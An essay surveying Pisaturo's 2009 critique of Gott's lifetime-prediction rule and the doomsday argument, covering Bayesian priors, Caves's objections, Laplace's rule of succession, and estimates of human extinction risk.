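# Pisaturo's "Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future" and the dispute over Gott's rule and the doomsday argument

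## Gott's rule, the doomsday argument and their critics, 1983 to 2008

Ronald Pisaturo's "Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future," published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2009, criticizes two arguments about how long things last. One is the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule for predicting the lifetime of almost anything from its age alone. The other is the doomsday argument, which holds that human extinction is probably nearer than the ordinary evidence suggests. Pisaturo rejects Gott's derivations but keeps one of his formulas, and he says the doomsday argument rests on a confusion between the time humanity has left and its total lifespan. By then, physicists and philosophers had been disputing both arguments for years.

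### Gott's rule

In the summer of 1969 Gott, who had just graduated from Harvard, visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he had no special knowledge of East–West relations. But he was there on holiday, not to watch the wall go up or come down, so he reasoned that his visit fell at a random moment in its life. That gave him a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of its life. At the start of that period the wall would have three times its present age still ahead of it, and at the end only a third. He told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

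Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, turned the holiday reasoning into a general rule, which he derived by what he calls the delta-t argument. A thing's past duration (its present age) is $t_p$, its future duration is $t_f$, and its total duration is $T = t_p + t_f$. The argument assumes the temporal Copernican principle, that the moment of observation is not special and so is equally likely to fall anywhere within $T$. The chance of observing the thing in the first tenth of its life is then one in ten, and in general, for any fraction $X$, the probability that $t_p \le XT$ is $X$.

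The rest is rearrangement. If $t_p$ is at most $XT$, then $T$ is at least $t_p/X$, and $t_f$ is at least $(1/X - 1)\,t_p$. Put $Y$ for $1/X - 1$, so that $X = 1/(1+Y)$, and the result is Gott's rule:

$P(t_f \ge Y t_p) = 1/(1+Y)$

Under Gott's rule, a thing has a 1/2 chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and a 1/3 chance of lasting at least twice as long again. Gott usually quotes a 95% range. The probability of surviving at least another 1/39 of the present age is 39/40, and the probability of surviving at least another 39 times the present age is 1/40, so the probability of ending between those two points is 38/40, or 95%. For *Homo sapiens*, which is about 200,000 years old, the range is 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. Gott finds it sobering that this resembles the record of other species, since mammal species last two million years on average.

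However, Gott's rule gives a different forecast when applied to births instead of years. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, reports Gott's forecast for births. With about 70 billion people born so far, the rule puts the number still to come between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion. The present birth rate is then unlikely to continue for more than 19,000 years, a limit about 400 times lower than the one Gott got by applying the rule to years.

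Gott says a wedding guest should not use the rule to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guest is there to see it begin. Where statistics exist, as they do for human life spans, he says they give better predictions than the rule. He thinks the rule is most useful for something like the human race, for which there are no such statistics.

### The missing prior

The delta-t argument has a gap. Its premise concerns the age of a thing with a given total duration, but its conclusion concerns the total duration of a thing with a given age. Getting from one to the other requires Bayes's theorem, which needs a prior probability, meaning how likely each total duration was before one considered the thing's age. The theorem combines this prior with the new evidence to give a posterior probability. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) shows why the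 prior matters with the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight and has the detonators in a suitcase. The terrorist should obviously not use the age of the stones to estimate how much longer they will stand.

P. Buch pointed out the gap in a 1994 letter to Nature and supplied a Bayesian calculation. Let $w(T)$ be the prior density for the total duration $T$. Given $T$, the present age $t_p$ is uniform on the interval from 0 to $T$, so its density is $1/T$. The posterior is therefore proportional to $w(T)/T$ for $T$ of at least $t_p$, and zero for shorter durations. If the prior is proportional to $1/T$, the posterior is $t_p/T^2$, and the probability that $T$ is at least $(1+Y)t_p$ is $1/(1+Y)$, which is Gott's rule.

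The $1/T$ prior, named after Harold Jeffreys, gives the same weight to every order of magnitude, so a lifetime between one and ten years is as likely as one between ten and a hundred, and so on without end. The weights therefore add up to infinity, and Buch concluded that Gott's rule was unreasonable. In his 1994 reply, Gott endorsed Buch's calculation but denied that the infinity mattered, because the posterior adds up to 1 and predictions depend only on the posterior.

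Gott seems to be right on that technical point, but it is harder to believe that anyone has ever held such a prior about a wall. Gott suggested cutting the prior off at some huge lifetime, such as $10^{5,000,000}$ years. Olum calculates that only five of those five million orders of magnitude lie between one year and 100,000 years, so someone with this prior who didn't yet know the Berlin Wall's age would have had to give it a one-in-a-million chance of a lifetime in that range.

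### The Carter–Leslie argument

The doomsday argument proper originated separately, with the astrophysicist Brandon Carter. Historians of the argument usually date it to 1983, but according to Bostrom, Carter did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie set it out in print in 1989. The argument concerns birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births, which is about 60 billion for people alive now.

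Suppose that either 80 billion humans will ever live, which leaves 20 billion births to come, or 80 trillion will. Suppose also that the ordinary evidence about asteroids, wars and other dangers makes the two totals equally likely. If a person is equally likely to have any place in the birth order, the chance of being the 60-billionth human is 1 in 80 billion if the total is smaller and 1 in 80 trillion if it is larger. That rank is therefore 1,000 times as probable if the total is smaller. Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds by that factor, so even odds become 1,000 to 1 in favor of the smaller total, a probability of about 99.9%.

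A different prior changes the result but not the factor. Someone who gave the short hypothesis only 5% ends at about 98%, and someone who gave it one in a million ends at about one in a thousand. Gott's rule differs mainly in having a prior built in, so everyone who agrees on humanity's age must reach the same forecast, whereas Carter and Leslie take whatever prior a person has and shift it towards smaller totals. Monton and Kierland (2006) observe in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott's argument can even be the more optimistic of the two. A pessimist who saw almost no hope of humanity lasting another million years would have to become more hopeful on adopting Gott's rule, but could only become more pessimistic on adopting the Carter–Leslie argument.

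The key premise is that one is equally likely to have any place in the order. Bostrom named this the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which one should reason as if one were a random member of all the observers in a chosen reference class. Here the class contains all humans who will ever live.

A rival principle, the self-indication assumption (SIA), cancels the shift. It holds that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Olum, who defends SIA, adopts a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. A person in one of the rooms who follows SSA alone at first gives heads a probability of 1/2. On learning that the room number is ten or lower, this person raises the probability of heads to 99%, since such a low number would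 be very unlikely after tails. A person who also accepts SIA starts with a probability of 99% for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, and the low number brings that probability back to 1/2.

The same cancellation happens with birth rank. In the example above, SIA first multiplies the odds by 1,000 in favour of the 80 trillion, and the rank then multiplies them by 1,000 in favour of the 80 billion, leaving the prior unchanged. Dennis Dieks had proposed this reply before Olum. Bostrom illustrated a problem with SIA by imagining a "presumptuous philosopher". Given two otherwise equally good cosmological theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers, the philosopher declares that one a trillion times as likely and tells the physicists that they don't need to run an experiment. Olum accepts this conclusion, provided the two theories really did start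 out about equally likely, and adds that very large universes may deserve very small priors.

### Caves's criticism

The physicist Carlton Caves read about Gott's rule in The New Yorker in 1999 and thought it had to be wrong. Caves (2000), *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, begins its case against the rule with examples. In one, a prisoner knows that gas will fill the cell 30 minutes after a timer starts, and wakes to find the timer at 20 minutes. The prisoner knows that exactly ten minutes remain, but Gott's rule gives a probability of 2/3 that at least ten do. In another, a stranger walks in on a woman's fiftieth birthday party, and Gott's rule gives the woman a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

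*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) identifies a case in which Gott's rule is true. If many things of one kind start at random moments over a very long period, with total durations that follow the prior, then half of those in progress at a given moment will be in the first half of their lives, and a tenth in the first tenth. Gott's rule holds exactly for this collection, whatever the prior. But it holds for a single thing drawn from the collection only when the person drawing it does not know its age, and without the age that person cannot calculate Gott's upper limit on its future duration, which is 39 times the age.

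When the age comes to light, only those members of the collection with that age are relevant. Among them the total durations follow the prior again, except that every duration shorter than the age has dropped out. If $\Pi(t)$ is the prior probability of lasting at least a time $t$, the prediction should be

$P(t_f \ge Y t_p \mid t_p) = \Pi((1+Y)t_p)\,/\,\Pi(t_p)$

and the Copernican principle has gone out of it altogether. For a person of 50, this amounts to consulting a table of life spans.

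Caves attributes the Buch–Gott calculation's different result to a missing factor of $T$. Suppose that half the storms on some planet last one hour and half last 100 hours. A traveller who arrives at a random moment and finds a storm should think it 100 times as likely to be a long one, since long storms fill 100 times as many hours. The traveller then learns that the storm began within the last half hour, which is 100 times as likely for a short storm, so the odds return to even. Buch and Gott include the second adjustment, the likelihood of $1/T$, but omit the first, the factor of $T$. When both are included, they cancel.

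Olum notes that this closely resembles SIA. A longer-lasting thing is more likely to be there for someone to observe, just as a larger humanity is more likely to contain a given observer, and in both cases the correction exactly offsets the supposed evidence. But the factor of $T$ concerns actual storms at actual times and can be checked on a radioactive nucleus, where leaving it out gives the wrong decay law. SIA extends the reasoning to people who might never have existed. One can accept the correction for storms and still reject it for possible people, as Bostrom does. He raised the same objection to Gott in 1997 but rejects SIA.

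With the extra factor, Gott's rule for a thing of known age requires a prior of $1/T^2$ instead of $1/T$. The probability of lasting at least $t$ then falls off as $1/t$, and the ratio in the formula above becomes $1/(1+Y)$. This prior suits someone who knows that a thing is in progress but can identify no time scale for it, past or future. Caves allows that Gott's rule is the best bet available in that situation, but he thinks the situation is rare, because governments, magazines and plays all depend on human careers and generations.

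Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, agrees in reply that the weighting by $T$ belongs in the calculation when one has real statistics. If one does not know the typical duration, however, and gives every order of magnitude equal weight, he maintains that the things in progress still follow a $1/T$ prior and the rule holds. He does not claim that the problem has no scale, only that he does not know it. Caves himself remarks that the rule follows if the $1/T$ prior describes things already known to be in progress. They disagree about whether finding a thing in progress should count as evidence that things of its kind last long. Caves counts it as evidence, while Gott in effect assigns his prior of ignorance after the thing is known to be in progress.

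### Six old dogs

Caves also proposed a bet. In late 1999 he asked members of his department at the University of New Mexico about their dogs and deposited a notarized list of 24. Six were more than ten years old. For each of these, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so the six bets had an expected value of $3,000 to Gott and a 7 in 64 chance of a net loss.

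Gott refused Caves's bet, telling Physics World "I don't do bets" in *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). He called the bet biased because his formula applied to a dog picked at random from the list. He later explained that the oldest and youngest dogs are special by definition, and that he expected his 95% range to be right for at least 22 of the 24. Caves checked in 2008 and found that all six old dogs had died, so he would have won every bet.

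The reply about the random dog is correct, but it concedes most of Caves's point. A dog picked without regard to age is a draw from the whole collection, and nobody disputes the rule for such draws. The successes that Gott reports also come from samples of whatever was in progress on a given date, and the rule should do well on them under almost any prior. By 2007, 40 of the 44 New York plays and musicals running on the day his 1993 paper appeared had closed, all within his limits. Of 313 heads of state and government in office that day, 295 had fallen within the range and 17 outside it, with one case open. These results are not evidence that the rule works for a twelve-year-old dog, or for anything else singled out by its age.

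The bet does not count against using the rule for things about which we know almost nothing. Everybody knows roughly how long dogs live, and Gott had said in print that life-span statistics predict better than his formula. Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, quotes him recommending the formula for cases "where your prior information is weak", with intelligent species as an example. If the rule is meant only for such cases, Gott should not have applied it to his own life expectancy, as he did at 46, when he gave himself between 1.2 and 1,806 more years.

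### What survives of the rule

In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) called the argument self-refuting. In 2005 Bradley Monton added a note to the paper's web page saying he now thought Gott mostly right, and a year later he and Brian Kierland defended Gott.

Monton and Kierland imagine a park full of geysers on another planet. A visitor who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt finds two with running clocks beside them, which show that one has been erupting for minutes and the other for years. Nobody would be surprised to see the newer one stop, but it would be remarkable luck to catch the older one's last moment, so the visitor should expect the older geyser to go on for longer. Monton and Kierland call this a "Gott-like shift". They argue that in many circumstances greater age does make a longer future more likely, even where Gott's exact numbers are wrong.

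They make three replies to the charge that a factor of $T$ is missing. First, the prior may already describe things that exist now, in which case it already includes the factor. This is close to Gott's own answer. Second, the factor assumes that things of the kind are spread evenly through time, and one may know otherwise. If all the geysers there will ever be are erupting today, the longer-lasting ones are no more likely to be observed today than the others. Third, observers may be more likely to come across a thing at some stages of its life than at others, in which case the $1/T$ likelihood fails and the factors no longer cancel. The second and third replies rest on special information that a visitor will seldom have. The first is the important one, but it shows only that a reasonable person may apply the ignorance prior to things that exist now, as Gott does, not that Caves made a mistake.

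Monton and Kierland's general thesis can hold even if Caves is right. In his formula, the effect of age on a thing's prospects depends on how its risk of ending changes as it gets older. If the risk falls, greater age is evidence of a longer future. If the risk stays constant, as for a radioactive atom, age makes no difference. If it rises, as for people past infancy, greater age is evidence of a shorter future (an "anti-Gott-like" shift, in Monton and Kierland's terms). Caves calculates examples for the journal Nature, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. The chance is 13% if the risk is constant on a 60-year time scale, and about 30% if the risk declines with age, though more slowly than Gott's rule implies.

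Not knowing the risk can have the same effect as a falling risk. Each geyser may face a constant risk of stopping, but a visitor who learns that one has erupted for years can infer that it is more likely to be a durable kind.

Gott's rule happens to be nearly right for New York theatre. Olum collected the running times of Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 and found that their distribution peaks at 50 to 100 days and then falls roughly as $T^{-1.7}$. This is close to the $1/T^2$ that Gott's rule requires, which helps to explain his success with long-running shows. The rule does badly for shows that have just opened. It implies that a four-day-old show has a 97.5% chance of closing within the next 156 days, but the actual figure was 78%.

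Monton and Kierland leave the human species aside because it has complications of its own. Olum considers it, and doubts that humanity's age is much of a guide to how long it will last. The dangers he has in mind come from the technology to destroy ourselves, and they hardly depend on how many people lived before anyone had it. He also thinks that a sensible prior for humanity, unlike $1/T$ or $1/T^2$, has two peaks, one for destruction fairly soon and one for a very long future after our descendants have settled the galaxy.

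## What Pisaturo keeps of Gott's rule, and what it implies for human extinction

In the abstract of *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, Pisaturo calls Gott's arguments "flawed and contradictory". He nevertheless finds one of their conclusions plausible and mathematically equivalent to the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous two centuries ago. Pisaturo (2011) identifies this conclusion as the delta-t formula, which is Gott's rule, in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong*.

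The equivalence matters because Laplace's rule has no premise about when the observation is made. Someone who accepts Caves's criticism of the delta-t argument could still have a reason to use Gott's rule, if Laplace's assumptions are better than Gott's.

### From Laplace's rule to Gott's

Laplace's rule applies to repeated trials with a fixed but unknown chance of success. It assumes that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial, so after $n$ successes in $n$ trials, the next trial succeeds with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$.

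Laplace's sunrise example made the rule notorious. He put the start of recorded history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that people who quote this often omit Laplace's next remark, that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands the regularity of days and seasons. Augustus De Morgan, Laplace's main advocate in England, described such probabilities as "merely minima" that other knowledge could raise.

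The probability of $m$ further successes in a row comes from multiplying the rule by itself, with one more success on the record each time:

$\frac{n+1}{n+2} \times \frac{n+2}{n+3} \times \cdots \times \frac{n+m}{n+m+1} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$

Every factor in between cancels. The result is only about an even chance that the sun will rise every day for another 5,000 years, which is less reassuring than Laplace's famous odds.

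To reach Gott's rule, let the trials be equal intervals of time and count survival through an interval as a success. If each interval has length $h$, then $t_p = nh$ and $t_f = mh$, and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $h$ gives

$\frac{t_p + h}{t_p + t_f + h}$

As the intervals shrink, $h$ goes to zero and the fraction approaches $t_p/(t_p + t_f)$. When $t_f = Yt_p$, this equals $1/(1+Y)$, which is Gott's rule.

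The intervals have to shrink because otherwise the answer depends on their length. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, imagine two seismologists who have recorded no earthquakes in a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives another quiet decade a probability of 2/3. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21. As the intervals shrink, the probability approaches 1/2, and Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit.

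Sevilla and Erdil's rule also covers events that have already occurred. After $S$ events in a fixed period $T$, the probability of no event in a further period $t$ is $(1+t/T)^{-(S+1)}$, which is Gott's rule when $S$ is zero. With many events on record, the choice of rule makes little difference. Based on Chile's last 14 great earthquakes, their rule gives a 44% chance of no other before 2030, and Laplace's rule applied year by year gives 40%. Based on only the last three, their rule gives 38%, while Laplace's rule applied month by month gives 24%. For human extinction, the record will always contain zero events, so the prior matters a great deal.

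As the intervals shrink, Laplace's uniform prior over chances becomes a uniform prior over rates of ending, so a rate between zero and one per year is as likely as a rate between 100 and 101 per year. This prior makes long lives improbable from the start. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their rule makes low rates artificially unlikely, and they warn against relying on it when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* raises a similar objection to the original rule, which gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first interval and so typically overestimates the chance of anything unprecedented.

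This prior does, however, avoid Caves's objection. Under it, the probability of lasting at least a time $t$ falls off as $1/t$, as Caves showed Gott's rule requires for a thing of known age. So the equivalence with Laplace is real, but the rule still needs assumptions. A premise about when the observer arrives is replaced by two about the thing observed: that its risk of ending is constant, and that high rates should get as much initial weight as low ones.

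### Why survival is evidence

Monton and Kierland used geysers to show that a thing's age can predict a longer future even when the thing itself doesn't change. Suppose a geyser's yearly risk of stopping is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, so the average risk is about 5%. A geyser with the higher risk has only a 4% chance of lasting 30 years, while one with the lower risk has a 97% chance. If the geyser is still erupting after 30 years, the probability that it has the lower risk rises to 96%, and the average yearly risk falls to about 0.5%.

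Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out how general this is. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted longer to have longer futures, and it takes its name from a delicatessen whose regulars had a theory about comedians' careers. Many people had assumed that it required a risk that declines with age. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows that uncertainty about a constant risk is enough. If the rate of ending is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum $K$, the probability of lasting at least a time $t$ is

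$S(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-Kt}}{Kt}$

For large $Kt$ the exponential term vanishes and the probability falls as $1/t$, so anything old enough has an even chance of doubling its age, as in Gott's rule. This prior adds up to 1, unlike the one in the Buch–Gott calculation, so the old objection about infinite weights does not apply.

The Lindy effect can hold even if the risk is not constant. If the risk grows in proportion to age, with the same kind of uncertainty about its scale, survival falls as $1/t^2$, and an old thing has one chance in four of doubling its age. That chance is lower than under Gott's rule, but older things still have longer futures ahead of them, even though they are all wearing out. The effect disappears if the risk grows exponentially, as it does in human old age. It also fades eventually if the risk is known to exceed some minimum, because after a while we learn nothing more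 from survival.

Ord is more cautious about Gott's own argument, which he thinks depends on knowing "exactly nothing" about the thing being predicted. He also warns that predictions at the far end of such a distribution involve durations much longer than anyone has observed, and that some new phenomenon outside the model could cut that end off. The upper end of Gott's range for humanity, 7.8 million years, is one of these predictions.

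### Pisaturo's alternative

Pisaturo's own method starts from a different assumption, which the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1968 for cases where one knows almost nothing except the data. As Coolen (2005) explains in *On Nonparametric Predictive Inference and Objective Bayesianism*, $n$ past observations, arranged in order of size, divide the number line into $n+1$ gaps, including the open-ended gaps below the smallest and above the largest. Hill's assumption is that the next observation has probability $1/(n+1)$ of falling into each gap. He thought one could argue that this "constitutes the fundamental solution to the problem of induction".

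Suppose that three light bulbs have lasted two, five and nine months. Under Hill's assumption, a fourth bulb has a 1/4 chance of failing before two months, 1/4 between two and five, 1/4 between five and nine, and 1/4 of outlasting them all. The assumption does not determine how the probability is spread within a gap, so it does not give an exact chance that the bulb lasts more than six months. Frank Coolen's approach, nonparametric predictive inference, instead gives a lower and an upper probability. The lower probability, 1/4, includes only the gap above nine months, which lies wholly above six. The upper probability, 1/2, also includes the gap from five to nine, which lies partly above six.

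For trials that either succeed or fail, Coolen borrows a picture from Thomas Bayes. Each trial is a ball thrown onto a table, and it succeeds if it stops on the near side of a hidden line. After $n$ balls have all succeeded, $m$ more are thrown. If the farthest of all $n+m$ balls is one of the original $n$, every new ball must have succeeded too. Each ball is equally likely to be the farthest, so this happens with probability $n/(n+m)$. If a new ball is the farthest, it may or may not have crossed the line.

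Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner give these bounds in *Nonparametric predictive inference for voting systems*. After $n$ successes in $n$ trials, the probability that $m$ more all succeed is at least $n/(n+m)$ and at most 1. For example, if two components have passed a test, the probability that ten more will all pass is between 1/6 and 1. The upper bound is 1 because a record with no failures gives no evidence that failure is possible.

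The lower bound is Gott's rule. When $m = Yn$, it becomes $1/(1+Y)$ without shrinking the intervals. Sevilla and Erdil's two seismologists would both get 1/2, whether they counted decades or years. Laplace's figure is always slightly above the bound.

This fits Pisaturo's 2011 description of Gott's formula, which he said underestimates longevity and gives lower bounds on the probability of lasting a given time. Treating the formula as a lower bound is better than treating it as a forecast, because one can accept the bound without sharing the odd prior that would make it exact. *On probabilistic safety assessment in the case of zero failures* (Coolen 2006), one of the papers Pisaturo draws on, applies the method to safety records with no failures, and humanity's record of avoiding extinction is such a record.

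But even as a lower bound, Gott's formula is safe only for things that do not become more likely to end as they age. Hill's assumption requires the observations to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The years of a dog's life are not exchangeable, because a dog is much more likely to survive its second year than its fifteenth. Giving Caves's old dogs a probability of at least 1/2 of reaching twice their age would have been badly wrong.

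### Years or births

Exchangeability also bears on what to count. In the 2009 abstract, Pisaturo says he has found an objective standard for choosing between intervals of time, population and other measures of past longevity. In 2011 he gives such a standard, which is to use the unit for which the risk is constant. That means counting years if humanity faces the same risk every year, and births if it faces the same risk with every birth. The risk cannot have been constant both per year and per birth, because the number of births per year has risen enormously.

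The choice makes an enormous difference. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so Gott's rule gives the probability of extinction within the next century as

$\frac{100}{200{,}000 + 100} \approx 0.05\%$

Now count births. There have been about 60 billion, and Pisaturo, following Leslie, reckons on roughly 20 billion more in the next 150 years, or about 13 billion in a century. The same rule then gives

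$\frac{13}{60 + 13} \approx 18\%$

The second figure is about 360 times the first because a century is a tiny part of 200,000 years, while 13 billion births are more than a fifth of the 60 billion so far. At 13 billion births per century, those 60 billion would have taken only about 460 years, so for this forecast, counting births is like treating humanity as 460 years old.

The two figures contradict each other as forecasts but are compatible as lower bounds on the probability of survival, because a probability of at least 99.95% is also at least 82%. We still need to know which bound to believe. If the risk of extinction is constant per birth, the 99.95% bound is unjustified, and humanity's long prehistory, when few people were alive, is much less reassuring than its length in years suggests.

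Years are clearly the better unit for asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions, because the number of births doesn't affect how likely they are. There is a case for using births, or the number of people alive, for new infectious diseases, since more people give a disease more chances to emerge and spread. Because no single unit suits every danger, it would make more sense to estimate each risk in its own unit and multiply the probabilities of surviving them, assuming the risks are independent.

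Pisaturo's standard is objective in the sense that a fact about the danger determines whether to count years or births. Humanity's record of survival cannot supply that fact, because it contains no extinction whichever unit one counts. Anyone who applies the standard therefore needs independent knowledge of how the danger works. But someone who knows enough about asteroids to say that their risk is constant per year may well be able to estimate that risk from craters and telescope surveys, without using Gott's rule. Pisaturo credits Willard Wells, who wrote a 2009 book on human survival, with also seeing that the risk should determine the unit, and Gott with making a similar point in 1994.

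### Natural extinction

Counting years is reasonable for natural dangers, and we can learn a good deal from humanity's long record. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used that record, without choosing a prior, to ask how high the natural risk could be before humanity's survival so far became hard to believe. With a constant yearly risk $r$, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is about $e^{-200{,}000r}$. A risk of 1 in 14,000 per year would have given our species less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given it a 10% chance, so the true risk is probably below that too.

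The second bound is about 0.1% per century, twice the figure from Gott's rule. For the genus *Homo*, which has lasted about two million years, the corresponding bound is ten times lower. The three authors found these bounds consistent with the extinction rates of mammals. If a typical mammal species lasts two million years, its average risk is about 0.005% per century, a tenth of what Gott's rule gives for humans. Gott's rule therefore seems to overstate the risk here, as expected, because it gives low rates so little weight.

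Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought their bounds were unlikely to change much in light of the objection that our survival is no evidence because nobody would be here to discuss it if humanity had died out. Any living observer must belong to a species that has survived so far, but the species need not be 200,000 years old. If natural extinction were common, observers would more often find themselves in young species.

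Even if the natural risk of extinction were rising, the estimate would change little as long as the rise was gradual. In Ord's example, where the risk grows in proportion to age, the probability of extinction in the next century is about 0.1% instead of 0.05%.

### Dangers without a record

None of this applies to dangers that did not exist for most of those 200,000 years. Our ancestors' survival shows that ice ages and volcanoes seldom wipe out a species like ours, but it provides no evidence about nuclear weapons, which did not exist until 1945. In the terms of Hill's assumption, the years before and after 1945 are not exchangeable with respect to nuclear war, so the roughly 199,900 years before 1945 must be excluded from the calculation.

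Pisaturo keeps very little of Gott's rule. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing human extinction. From that record alone, Gott's rule gives a 55% probability that they will cause it within the next century. The figure is high largely because the rule's prior makes low extinction rates improbable, and 81 years is too short a record to correct this, so the figure is no reason for panic. Coolen's bounds show the uncertainty more clearly, putting the probability of surviving another century of nuclear weapons between 45% and 100%. For a danger only one year old, the lower bound is 1%, so one year of survival rules out almost no probability.

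Counting births doesn't solve the problem either. The figure it gives, 18% per century, is high only because so many people are being born, though someone who worries about modern technology may find it more believable than 0.05%. The calculation uses no information about technology, so the same number of births would give the same figure even if nobody had ever built a bomb.

Engineers have a similar difficulty with machines that may fail in new ways. Coolen (2011), in *Nonparametric predictive inference in reliability and risk*, describes extensions of the method to failure modes that are unobserved or unknown. But these extensions also require future cases to be exchangeable with past ones. They can allow for a rare fault that has not yet appeared in a batch of similar components, but not for a change in the design.

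## Does the doomsday argument confuse future with total duration?

Pisaturo's main objection to the Carter–Leslie argument does not depend on what he says about Gott or Laplace. He writes in the abstract of *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* that the argument's "key error is to conflate future longevity and total longevity". To apply Bayes's theorem as he does, Leslie needs the probability that humanity will have a certain total number of births, as judged by someone who does not yet know their own birth rank. Pisaturo says that Leslie instead uses the probability that humanity will end within a certain time from now.

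### The charge

Let $T_S$ and $T_L$ be the hypotheses that the total is short or long, $F_S$ and $F_L$ the hypotheses that the future is short or long, and $D$ the information that there have been 60 billion births so far. For totals, Bayes's theorem gives

$\frac{P(T_S \mid D)}{P(T_L \mid D)} = \frac{P(T_S)}{P(T_L)} \times \frac{P(D \mid T_S)}{P(D \mid T_L)}$

According to Pisaturo, the doomsday argument in effect uses this instead:

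$\frac{P(T_S \mid D)}{P(T_L \mid D)} = \frac{P(F_S)}{P(F_L)} \times \frac{P(D \mid T_S)}{P(D \mid T_L)}$

The likelihoods are the same, but the prior odds now concern the future.

Pisaturo takes his example from Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World*. Leslie states the theorem in terms of totals, then plugs in the chances that people will go on being born for 150 years or for many thousands of centuries. With 60 billion births past and about 20 billion to come in the next 150 years, Leslie treats the chance of extinction within that time as the chance that the total is 80 billion. In *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong*, Pisaturo calls this assumption absurd for anyone who doesn't know their birth rank.

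Suppose people who know that there have been 60 billion births consider threats such as bombs and asteroids, and put the chance of extinction within 150 years at 5%. Extinction by then would mean a total of between 60 and 80 billion births. People who don't know their birth rank could be the two-billionth human or the three-trillionth, so they have no obvious reason to give 5% to that one narrow range among a great many. Bayes's theorem requires a probability from before people learn their rank, but the 5% estimate depends on knowing it.

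Leslie was thinking about the future when he chose his prior. In *The end is nigh* (1996), he recalls that he first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and that the doomsday argument led him to raise it to 40%. Pisaturo allows one exception to his charge, Gott's 1994 reply to Buch, in which the $1/T$ prior does apply to total durations.

### "Soon" and "late"

Mark Greenberg raised a similar objection ten years before Pisaturo in *Apocalypse not just now*, a review for the London Review of Books. He argued that Leslie's two hypotheses, "Doom Soon" and "Doom Delayed", are both about how much time is left from the present. Anyone who considers the argument, in any century, is alive at the start of that remaining time under both hypotheses, so being alive then cannot favor one over the other.

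Bostrom (2002), in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, agrees that these words can mislead, because "soon" means a different total depending on who says it. He proposes naming the totals, for example 200 billion and 200 trillion, which are the same for a Roman and an astronaut.

This fixes the hypotheses but not their probabilities. In the same chapter, Bostrom says that the only legitimate way to get the prior is to assess the threats to human survival, and that people who reject the doomsday argument should use the same prior. People who make such assessments know roughly how many humans have lived. Pisaturo therefore thinks the error persists in Bostrom's version, even though its totals are explicit.

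### Using one kind of duration throughout

Pisaturo considers two ways to make the calculation consistent, using either only future durations or only total durations, and concludes that neither supports the doomsday argument's shift.

If the hypotheses specify only future durations, the likelihoods become $P(D \mid F_S)$ and $P(D \mid F_L)$, the chances of there having been 60 billion births given a short or a long future. If the length of the past is independent of the length of the future, these are equal, and learning the length of the past leaves the 5% unchanged. Leslie himself seems to assume independence. As Pisaturo points out to a reader of his post, Leslie expects humanity to be able to colonize the galaxy about 150 years from now, however many births there have already been.

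Independence can fail, as it did for the geysers, where a long eruption was evidence of a low risk of stopping. But in that case a long past makes a long future more likely, as we ordinarily learn from experience, and Leslie draws a different conclusion.

The calculation with totals only needs a prior for someone ignorant of their rank. An invented example, which is not Pisaturo's, shows what difference this makes. Let the prior for a total of $N$ births be proportional to $1/N$, from one birth up to $10^{15}$. The probability of a total between 60 and 80 billion is then

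$\frac{\ln(80/60)}{\ln(10^{15})} \approx 0.8\%$

Learning that there have been 60 billion births rules out every smaller total. If that is all one learns from it, the probability of a total between 60 and 80 billion rises to

$\frac{\ln(80/60)}{\ln(10^{15}/(6 \times 10^{10}))} \approx 3\%$

SSA multiplies the weight of each total $N$ by a likelihood of $1/N$, making the weight proportional to $1/N^2$. The probability rises again to 25%, which is also what Gott's rule gives when applied to births.

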